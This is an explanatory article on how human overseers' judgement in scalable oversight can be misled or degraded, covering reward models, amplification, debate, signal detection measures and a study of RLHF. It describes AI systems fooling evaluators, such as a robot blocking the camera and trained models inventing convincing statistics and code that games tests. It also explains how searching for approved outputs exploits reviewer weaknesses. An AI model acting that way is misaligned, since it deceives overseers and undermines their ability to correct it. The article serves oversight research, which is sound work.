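# Protecting human overseers' judgement when they are exposed to new inputs in scalable oversight

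## How human judgement enters AI training and why overseers must see new inputs

AI developers rely on human judgement to teach a system what to do and to check what it has done. AI safety researchers call the person who supplies this judgement the *overseer*. The term also covers a group of people, or a model that predicts what a person would say. *Scalable oversight* is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that an unaided person cannot judge reliably. It brings overseers into contact with questions, arguments and AI outputs unlike those they have judged before. *Exposure* means an overseer's contact with any input that could change how they judge. It can make them more competent, but it can also mislead them, wear them down or change their aims. Researchers have proposed several ways to protect overseers from these harms while letting them do their job.

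The example here is a reviewer of AI-written safety research. A company wants to know whether its new model is *scheming*, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. AI agents design tests, run them and write up the results, and the reviewer must decide whether the evidence justifies releasing the model. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline a similar research programme, in which agents do more of the work with each generation until people are evaluating finished projects, as a funding body would.

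### From ratings to a reward model

A *reward model* is a program that predicts how highly a person would rate an output, and it is a common means of turning human judgement into a training signal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built such models for simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The reward model assigned a number to each moment of behaviour. Writing R(A) for the total over clip A, the researchers fitted the model to the contractors' choices under the rule

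P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

If two clips have the same total, people should then choose each one half the time, and they should choose a clip whose total is one point higher about 73% of the time. Meanwhile, a learning algorithm changed the agent's behaviour to maximise predicted reward, and people then compared clips of the new behaviour. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. People gave feedback on under 1% of the agents' interactions with their surroundings, and the reward model scored the rest.

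Researchers soon applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes an OpenAI project in which people chose the better of two summaries. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, also learned from a reward model based on human preferences, as *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) recounts. A company could train research agents the same way. The reviewer would compare pairs of research reports, a reward model would learn the reviewer's preferences, and the agents would learn to write reports that the reward model scores highly.

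Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This covers lapses of attention but not consistent errors. If one kind of output fools a rater every time, a reward model fitted to that rater's judgements learns the mistake too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* gives a small example from the same period. A robot that was meant to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the human evaluators to be grasping it. The developers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

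### Tasks that people cannot judge unaided

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) order tasks by what a person can contribute. For some tasks, such as labelling an image, a person can show the system what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, a person cannot demonstrate the task but can recognise success. For a third group, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for a person to find without help, so a reward model trained on human ratings has no reliable ratings to learn from.

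Much safety research belongs in this last group, according to Bowkis and colleagues. Researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal. If ten reports each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, a reviewer who treats them as independent will feel reassured, yet all ten may rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work. Agents also make errors that no human colleague would make. One might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so alert the model to the test. Agents that learn from the reviewer's approval also keep the kinds of error that the reviewer misses. Bowkis and colleagues support this mainly by argument, and most of the errors they cite from existing models are ones that people can still catch.

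Proposals for scalable oversight give the overseer help. *Amplification* lets the overseer answer a hard question by consulting many helpers on its parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the helpers are copies of the AI system in training. Our reviewer would ask one copy whether the test code matches its description, another whether the model could have recognised the test, and a third whether the ten reports share an assumption, and would then use the answers to write a verdict. *Distillation* trains a faster model to imitate the verdicts that the reviewer and helpers reach slowly together. Copies of the faster model become the helpers in the next round, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as a human answering questions with access to model M, and describes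 the cycle as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. Their system learned almost as quickly as one that received the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, so the experiments do not show whether people can split real questions this way.

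The cycle aims to produce an agent that does what its overseer would want, and *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* notes that repeated amplification defines "would want". In 2016 Paul Christiano, the main author of the approach, described an ideal form of the process called *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an imagined tree of copies of one person, in which each copy can ask further copies questions before answering. Christiano offered it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement, though one copy's error may spread to the copies that consulted it.

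*Debate* sets two AI systems against each other in front of a human judge. Both see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. In the reviewer's case, one system might defend the claim that the new model is safe while the other attacks the weakest of the ten reports. The reviewer follows that one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, without surveying every argument on the subject. The method depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They proved that a fast but limited judge can settle a far wider class of mathematical problems through debates between perfect players than by checking single answers. Human judges make mistakes, unlike the algorithm that acts as judge in the proof, and later work on debate tries to tolerate some of these mistakes. The judge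 in their one experiment was also a program, which had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose the pixels.

### Oversight still ends with a person

Little of this is used in practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical. Even if companies adopted these methods, a person would still judge the debate or weigh the helpers' answers.

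Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that present oversight "bottoms out in human judgement". To measure how accurate that judgement is, they gathered 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, some of which involved spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. Committees of three unassisted people were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model on 65.3%. The committees were right where the model was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect method of choosing between the two would have scored 78.0%. The team had picked tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the near-tie is little evidence about easier work, but it does give a reason to keep people involved where models still fail.

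People cannot look at everything, though. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the agent's next action is. The cases that reach a person would then likely include the hard and unusual ones.

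### Why overseers must see new inputs

New inputs are needed to achieve competence on hard tasks, cover the situations the system will meet, and discover the overseers' own weak points. This rules out the simplest way to protect overseers, which would be to show them only familiar material.

A reviewer who has never seen a certain kind of argument is poorly prepared to judge it, and must still judge it even with helpers. Christiano and colleagues point out that amplification has no external measure of a good answer. The standard comes from how the person combines the helpers' replies, which requires value judgements as well as facts. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions will remain hard. For example, the reviewer may have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model apply to the new model, and experts can disagree about that.

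Contact with AI output can raise competence, at least over a short task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave ten people either specialised exam questions or questions on a story of about 5,000 words that they had five minutes to consult. They could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided score by up to 36. The experiment measured correct answers on multiple-choice questions and did not test whether long contact changes a person's standards.

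Overseers must keep seeing new inputs because a system's behaviour changes during training and leads to situations that earlier judgements did not cover. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In the video game Pong, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. The early comparisons had captured only part of what the game rewards. The comparisons in this test came from the game's own score, so human error did not cause the failure. Even a flawless judge has to keep judging as the system changes. Amplification similarly requires training questions that include every kind of subquestion the overseer will ask. If a reviewer has rated only simple honesty tests, the reward model has no sound basis for scoring research built on concepts that agents invented later.

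Exposure also shows where an overseer fails. The developers of the grasping robot added their white lines after a robot exploited the evaluators' difficulty in seeing what was happening. To find such failures before they do damage, Bowman and colleagues develop *sandwiching*, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model knows more than the overseers but less than experts. The overseers work with the model, without expert help, until they are satisfied with the result, and then experts grade it. In Bowman and colleagues' first trial, answer keys replaced the experts. For the reviewer's work, Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

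Such tests work only where someone can recognise the mistake or check it against an answer key. If a mistaken argument persuades the reviewer and every available expert, seeing it reveals no weak point and may make them all worse judges.

### The dilemma of exposure

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Wei Dai notes that machine-learning systems can fail on inputs unlike their training data and on *adversarial examples*, inputs that look harmless but cause errors. Dai sees no reason to suppose that human values are free of similar faults, and suspects that they make sense only within a small range of situations. In one of Dai's examples, a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, and whether saving it first or having identical copies elsewhere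 makes a difference. Ordinary moral instincts developed without such cases, and always leaving the game running could waste resources that might have done more good.

In the discussion that followed, Dai described a dilemma for an AI that sincerely wants to help. It will face choices that it cannot settle from what it knows of a person's wishes, and it may not know how to ask the person without corrupting them, for instance by framing the question in a way that shifts the values it is asking about. If the AI is too cautious to ask, it fails to act or makes poor choices because they seem safe, but if it is less cautious, it may corrupt the person while trying hard not to.

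Other researchers answered that people can reason explicitly as well as react, that this reasoning has worked well in environments far from those in which humans evolved, and that it should often catch a misleading case. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning check each other, but replied that both can err in the same direction and that some false arguments are extremely persuasive. A check that usually works against other people might also fail against a much more persuasive source. Neither side had experiments to settle the matter. Christiano agreed that some inputs make people behave badly, and differed from Dai mainly on how urgent the problem was compared with building AI that tries to help at all.

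Christiano said of HCH that a more guarded person makes the system less capable and more likely to reflect that person's interests. The same trade-off arises in training, where a reviewer who refuses to read any argument built on unfamiliar concepts will not be misled by such arguments but also cannot approve the sound ones.

### Overseers and users

Dai's dilemma concerns an AI and the person it serves, who need not be the person who trained it. Christiano distinguishes the overseer, who supplies the judgements from which the system learns to reason helpfully, from the user, whose wishes the finished system tries to carry out. He pictured the overseer as something like an engineer at Google and the user as a visitor to its website. In the safety research example, the reviewer is an overseer, and the people who later rely on the released model are its users.

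Overseers and users need to be considered separately because the remedies differ. A company can select and train its overseers, give them breaks, restrict what each of them sees and replace one whose judgement has worsened. Christiano expected most human weaknesses to survive training, so he also wanted methods that work with fallible overseers, such as *security amplification*, which combines overseers into a group that is harder to mislead than any member. These remedies do not fully apply to users, because the system exists to serve what the user wants and a trained supervisor cannot stand in for them. For users, Christiano looked to research on how people deliberate well, AI that helps people work out what they want, and institutions and default settings that shield their values from pressure.

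The protections in the following sections are mainly for overseers. They also matter to users, because overseers judge during training how the system should treat the people it will serve. An overseer who comes to approve of flattery or pressure will train the system to flatter or pressure its users.

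## What counts as degraded judgement

*Degraded judgement* is judgement that exposure to an input has made worse, because overseers make more errors, apply a different standard or pursue different aims. Not every changed verdict counts, since some changes are improvements. *Corruption* is the severe form, in which an input makes overseers stop pursuing the aims that others trusted them to pursue. An *attack* is an input that consistently causes corruption or serious error, whether or not anyone designed it to. For example, an AI system that learns from a reviewer's approval could produce attacks without planning to.

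Suppose a company's reviewer approves an AI-written safety research report in January and rejects the same report in June. The reviewer may have been careless on one of those days. They may have picked up a false belief, become stricter, or started to want something other than a sound decision. Or they may have learned something true that exposes a flaw in the report. The company sees the same rejection in every case, but each cause needs a different response. Rest helps a careless reviewer but doesn't correct a false belief. Shielding reviewers from anything that could change their judgement would also stop them from learning.

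### Five ways a verdict can change

*Random error* varies from one occasion to the next without a consistent direction. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that one idea would appear in both. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. Individual scores changed much more. The team calculated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of opinion. Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence of random error than of a shared drift in standards.

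Groups can reduce random error. If three reviewers each make a mistake on 10% of reports, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong on only 2.8%. *Systematic error* goes in the same direction whenever an overseer sees a certain kind of input. A vote doesn't help if one misleading statistic fools all three reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research agents' mistakes to be concentrated where reviewers make systematic errors, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "biased and context-sensitive judgement" among five bottlenecks in human supervision in *AI alignment is a human problem*. Overseers have some systematic errors from the start, and exposure can add more, as when a reviewer reads a hundred reports that treat a weak honesty test as decisive and comes to treat it that way too.

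A *shifted standard* means that the overseer demands more or less of the same work. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models, provides good evidence of this. Visitors can pick a winner, declare a tie or reject both answers as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Voters whom the team could track by network address also became harsher, so newcomers do not explain the whole rise. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people still ranked the models as before.

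Chen and colleagues think that expectations rose as AI in general improved. Their data cannot distinguish a higher standard from closer scrutiny that finds more faults in the same answer, and closer scrutiny would be a gain in skill. A higher standard can also be right. A reviewer who hears that a model will control hospital equipment should want stronger evidence than before. When the overseer is an AI model, a change in the wording of its instructions may be enough to shift its standard. For example, *Who Drifted* (2026) includes a harsher set of instructions for an AI judge, under which it must choose the lower score whenever it is undecided between two.

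An overseer with *changed aims* uses their judgement for a different purpose. A reviewer may begin by trying to find out whether the model is safe and end by trying to please the research agents, defend an earlier verdict or advance a cause they have read about. They may still be as good at finding flaws as before. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides human preferences into passing wants, practical goals, lasting commitments and abstract values, and reviews research showing that all of them change over time. A reviewer who approves a bad report in order to go home early has given in to a passing want and will probably be back to normal the next morning. One who approves it because they no longer think that deception by an AI matters has changed a value, and is unlikely to have changed back by then.

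Learning can look like any of these from outside. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine software and machine-learning practitioners who used a program to draw up criteria for checking a language model's outputs. Most started from criteria that the program suggested, while two graded some outputs first. As the participants graded, they revised old criteria and added new ones, which the researchers called *criteria drift*. One of the two who graded first found rules that the instructions to the model had left out. A company should welcome this kind of change, since the participant had noticed requirements that the task already had. But seeing outputs may also narrow people's attention. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), some of the concerns that people had listed in advance became rarer once they had seen outputs. If their attention did narrow, a reviewer's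 new criteria may likewise fit recent reports better than the job as a whole.

### Measuring sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart and how readily they raise the alarm. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong.

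In this theory, each report leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, which we can picture as a number. Flawed reports tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer flags every report above some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the share of flawed reports that the reviewer catches and F the share of sound reports that the reviewer wrongly flags. If both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, then, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out,

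d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The value of c is negative for a reviewer who flags readily and positive for one who is reluctant to flag.

A reviewer who catches 90% of flawed reports and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2.56 (1.28 + 1.28) and a c of 0. The table compares this baseline with two changes that might follow months of exposure.

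| Reviewer | Flawed reports caught | Sound reports wrongly flagged | d′ | c | Correct verdicts if half the reports are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 90% |
| With a stricter standard | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 | 86% |
| With lower sensitivity | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80% |

The stricter reviewer distinguishes sound from flawed work as well as before but flags more of both. A company that tracked only the share of correct verdicts would see a fall from 90% to 86% and might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had lost skill. The reviewer with lower sensitivity has lost skill, because sound reports now look more like flawed ones. They still catch 90% of flawed reports, but their c has changed because the sound group has moved closer to the flawed group, which shifts the midpoint between them. A change in c therefore does not prove that the reviewer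 has moved the threshold.

Whether the stricter standard is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how common flaws are. In 200 reports, half of them flawed, the stricter reviewer catches 7 more flaws and wrongly flags 15 more sound reports. The stricter standard is then better if a missed flaw does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm. If only one report in 20 is flawed, each extra flaw caught comes with about 41 extra false alarms.

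Real overseers can do much worse than this imaginary reviewer. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. These rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72, so the experts were less sensitive than our reviewer and more reluctant to object. On a measure that does not depend on any threshold, experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct output 77% of the time, close to the 79% that a d′ of 1.13 implies.

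Exposure can also shift the criterion of AI overseers without reducing their sensitivity. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a long account of how carefully another AI had checked them, which made some of these overseers more suspicious. When the evidence did not state which restaurant it described, false alarms rose from 39% without an account to 60% with the most elaborate one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, and the criterion (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.58, but sensitivity (d′) did not fall. The overseers caught nearly every error in every condition because the review that exposed it was always in view, so the experiment could not show how they would handle a well-hidden flaw. It also did not have people judge the same items.

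A company could track changes in a human reviewer's judgement by mixing old reports with known flaws into the new ones. Any change in verdicts on the old reports must then come from the reviewer. The Arena study made a similar correction by subtracting the monthly change in verdicts on other unchanged models, which reduced the average rise in double rejections from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

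This only works for reports whose flaws someone already knows. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute post on debate, assumes a limit on how often people err. A commenter asked how an experiment could verify that limit on questions with no known answers. Sensitivity has the same weakness. It is also a poor measure of a reviewer's aims, since a reviewer can do well on old test reports and still approve a flawed report whose conclusion they want to be true.

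### Dai's comparison with machine-learning models

Answer keys are hardest to come by for questions of value, and Wei Dai's comparison between human values and machine-learning models suggests that people may judge such questions badly once the inputs become strange. The comparison depends on the *input distribution*, meaning how often each kind of input turns up. Judgement that works well on one distribution may fail after a *distribution shift*, when the mix of inputs changes. Dai's argument can be set out in five steps:

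1. Machine-learning models learn from a limited range of inputs, and can fail on inputs outside it or built to fool them.
2. Human values also developed in a limited range of situations.
3. There seems to be no reason to expect human values to escape the same kinds of failure.
4. Human values therefore probably make sense only in a small region of possible inputs.
5. Powerful AI will take people outside that region. By looking for what people most want or like, it may in effect search for the inputs on which their values fail.

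Experiments support the claim about models. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models answered reading questions less accurately as the wording of the passages drifted, and that step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. Applying the claim to people relies on analogy, and nobody has measured the range of situations in which human values stay sensible. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) offers some indirect support. It argues that in many domains people have no preference until someone asks them, and reports that removing only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for nearly one prompt in five. But those raters judged the sort of material AI companies use today, which is far less strange than the situations Dai has in mind.

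**Explicit reasoning.** In the discussion of Dai's post, one researcher expected people's quick moral reactions to be badly wrong outside present-day surroundings, but thought careful reasoning generalises better than machine-learning models, which can fail on inputs very close to their training data. Dai replied that reasoning might reach correct answers given enough time and friendly discussion, but perhaps only for a small fraction of people, and that it often goes wrong before then. Dai suggested Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as examples of people exploiting these errors in one another. The researcher agreed on balance that human reasoning would probably fail against some wrong arguments, but still thought this was less clear than it is for models.

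Another commenter instead trusted instinct more than reflection. Someone may reason their way to a grand theory that calls for killing a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may stop them. Dai answered that gut feelings come from too narrow a range of experience to be reliable in new situations. If instinct and reasoning are to check each other, as Dai later proposed, a reviewer should treat a clash between them as a reason to stop and get help.

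Paul Christiano accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what the analogy to security flaws in machine-learning models added. He thought the details of the two problems and their available solutions were very different. Dai replied that the analogy made human failures seem more common. Dai had previously thought of them as something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. The analogy suggested that people behave well only on a small range of inputs and badly on those all around it, and so should be trusted much less.

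Dai and Christiano disagree partly because they measure different things. Dai describes how many possible inputs are bad. Christiano, in his work on security, measures how hard it is to find a bad one, and he considers people fairly secure because other people cannot reliably exploit them. Both could be right, since most bad inputs may never turn up. But even a few bad inputs can matter a great deal when something is searching for them. Suppose that one draft report in 1,000 contains a false argument that the reviewer would like better than any sound report. A reviewer who sees one random draft has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing such an argument. If an agent writes 5,000 drafts and submits the one it correctly predicts the reviewer will like best, the reviewer will see a false argument more than 99% of the time.

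An image classifier that calls a panda a gibbon is wrong because the picture shows a panda, but one commenter asked what a person's values could be wrong about if those values are the standard. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and thought that anyone who persuaded them to prefer one would be changing the commenter's beliefs about the situations, not their values.

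Dai had no formal definition of a value error, but argued that some values are more arbitrary than others. Values about familiar situations that a person learned in childhood, or that have a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value that someone holds because a cosmic ray once struck their brain. A person's value judgements in a bizarre situation seem more like the cosmic ray case. Dai partly accepted the point about indifference. People apply their values to a mental picture of a situation, and they may be unable to form one if the situation is too alien. But an attacker could also target how people form that picture. Dai suggested that ineffective charities may exploit the part of the mind that judges whether we are helping others.

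Evolutionary history may offer another standard. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that at least some human values are "epistemically defective" because of how natural selection shaped them, meaning that we lack good grounds for trusting them. If these arguments succeed, some values can be faulty even in familiar situations, without a distribution shift. That would weaken Dai's argument, which assumes that human values make most sense in those situations.

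People may recognise an error in their judgement only after it has done harm, which a further objection overlooks. The objection is that if people can never recognise the inputs on which their values fail, the problem has no solution, and if they can, their full set of values did not fail. But someone may recognise only after a year that a social media habit served none of their aims, and they cannot get that year back. An overseer who recognises an error after the company has released the model is in a similar position.

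Degraded judgement is easier to define for overseers than for people in general, because a company gives overseers a specific task. An overseer asked to find out whether a model is scheming can fail at that task whether or not there are objective moral truths. Degraded judgement is hardest to define when the task itself requires a value judgement.

### Would the overseer accept being persuaded?

Christiano proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Under this test, an evaluation has gone wrong if a reviewer who fully understood how it worked would not think that it should have persuaded them. He was concerned with *unreasonably compelling* arguments, which convince people without giving them good reason to be convinced. If a reviewer trusts a forecast that they will hear a certain research agent's argument, evaluate it correctly knowing its source, and come to believe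 that the model is safe, they can accept that conclusion without hearing the argument.

Suppose the reviewer came to trust an honesty test and now looks back at why. If they trusted it because ten reports relied on it, and they find that copies of a single agent wrote all ten, they will probably conclude that this should not have persuaded them. They may well be content if they trusted it because another team built a deliberately dishonest model and the test caught it in 48 of 50 trials. This check concerns how the reviewer was persuaded, so they can apply it before anyone knows whether the new model is safe.

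A reviewer can be convinced by both the argument and the record of how they evaluated it, and still be wrong. Christiano saw two possible causes. A step in the record may contain a hidden, unreasonably compelling argument, in which case the reviewer can split that step into smaller ones and examine each. Or the steps may be fine, but the reviewer is misled about whether together they justify the conclusion. The reviewer could then examine a record of how they judged the first record, and so on.

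This leads to what Christiano called a fixed point, an argument that survives every such review. The reviewer finds the argument convincing, then reviews that judgement and concludes that the argument should have convinced them, and so on at every level. If such an argument exists and is false, more levels of review cannot stop it. An attacker would only have to find it once, so this kind of review could make an overseer no more secure than the argument is hard to find.

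Christiano was unsure how much to worry. He thought a plainly wrong argument might have this property, but he found it very hard to construct a plausible example. He also thought an argument that keeps convincing someone under such careful review may simply be convincing for reasons they endorse, and then it is unclear why anyone should call it an attack.

One way a false argument might pass the endorsement test is that the reviewer holds a mistaken assumption and uses it at every level. Someone who assumes that results from small models always carry over to large ones will accept a report that relies on this, and will later approve of having accepted it. They understand how they were persuaded and lack only a fact about large models. This is ordinary systematic error, which the endorsement test was not designed to detect. New evidence or a colleague who doesn't share the assumption might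 expose it.

An argument could also change the standard that the reviewer uses to judge it. For example, a long essay might persuade the reviewer to treat any unease about AI as prejudice. When they look back, they no longer count the unease that might have warned them as evidence, so the essay passes. The result of the test therefore depends on when the reviewer takes it. In June, they might approve a process that they would have rejected in January, before reading the essay. Christiano's imagined forecast is made before the reviewer sees the argument, which suggests asking the January reviewer, but that person may not yet know enough to understand the process. A colleague who reads the record of the evaluation but not the essay could be a compromise.

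Some judgements are also hard to review because they have no visible steps. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture that causes a person to panic and give an irrational answer. The record would show only that the answer felt right. He suggested varying the details of the question and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. He also believed people could test parts of his approach on each other without waiting for powerful AI, but he supported the approach mostly with arguments.

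### Hard cases

Suppose an agent flatters the reviewer into rejecting a rival agent's report, and the report happens to be flawed. A signal detection analysis would count the rejection as a correct detection. It fails Christiano's test, because the reviewer would be unhappy to learn that flattery had produced it. In this case, how the reviewer reached the verdict is a better guide to whether their judgement was degraded than whether the verdict was correct, because the same flattery would have worked just as well against a sound report.

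An experience can change someone's mind without an argument. In another discussion of Dai's ideas, a researcher quoted a blogger's account of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had thought waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. The blogger found it hard to say what Hitchens had learned, since he must have already known that it was very unpleasant. It would be odd to call this degraded judgement just because no chain of reasons produced it. But powerful experiences can also mislead people, and the strength of an experience does not show whether it has done so. Hitchens could at least say afterwards that he better understood what he had been defending.

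The hardest case is a lasting change in moral views. Suppose the reviewer initially sees no moral question in deleting a test model. After six months of reading reports that include AI-written philosophy, they think deletion may wrong the model, and they refuse to approve experiments that end in deletion.

The first step is to check that the reviewer's view has really changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions. Among the 404 participants they analysed, answers to the same choice changed about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some people seemed to answer partly at random, while others came to consider fewer features of the patients. The paper distinguishes "legitimate" change, such as from reflection,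 from arbitrary change caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. One new answer from the reviewer would therefore be weak evidence of a changed view, but a steady change over several months, with reasons, would be hard to explain as noise.

The company could next check whether the reviewer still catches known flaws in old reports unrelated to deletion as reliably as before. If so, general fatigue or confusion is unlikely to explain the new moral view. This would not settle whether the view is an improvement. Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be reflectively endorsed, well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation, and the reviewer's change could meet the first condition but fail the last. If the agents learned from the reviewer's approval, they may have written many essays on the moral status of AI and kept producing the kind that swayed this reviewer. The collection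 could then be one-sided even if each essay was honest. To apply Christiano's test properly, the reviewer would have to know about this selection and read the best replies to the essays. If they still held the new view afterwards, and colleagues who had not read the essays found the reasoning sound, the company would have a fair case for treating the change as learning, but not proof, because the reviewer and colleagues might all share the same mistake.

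How the reviewer acts on the new view also matters. They might tell the company, explain their reasons and ask someone else to judge the experiments that involve deletion. The company would then know that the reviewer's values had changed and could still trust their reports. If the reviewer instead kept quiet and approved unsafe work to save a model from deletion, they would have abandoned the aims the company trusted them to pursue. This counts as corruption in the sense used here, even if they are right that deletion wrongs the model.

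## What exposure to AI outputs does to people's judgement

Contact with AI outputs can harm people's judgement in at least three ways. Training may favour outputs that people approve of even when those outputs are wrong. AI systems may argue people out of sound opinions. Months of repetitive checking may tire overseers, make them complacent, weaken their skills or shift their standards. Experiments support each of these to some degree, but most participants were members of the public, and the main exceptions were doctors. Few researchers followed up with participants weeks or months later, and none of the studies below followed people whose regular job is to oversee advanced AI systems.

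### Outputs selected for approval

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system to produce outputs that a reward model predicts people will like. The system can therefore earn reward for outputs that seem right but are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong outputs harder to catch when nobody intends it to.

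The researchers trained two small language models. One answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could read the passage but had only three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

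For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers to this type of question. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, because the students tended to write only a few simple tests themselves.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before RLHF | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
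|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more correct after training, but evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They were still trying, and those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

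The trained reading model invented more convincing statistics and kept its arguments consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

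The experiment measured a change in the outputs and did not test whether the evaluators became worse judges of anything else. The time limit also made the reading task very hard. Evaluators were wrong about 41% of the time even before RLHF.

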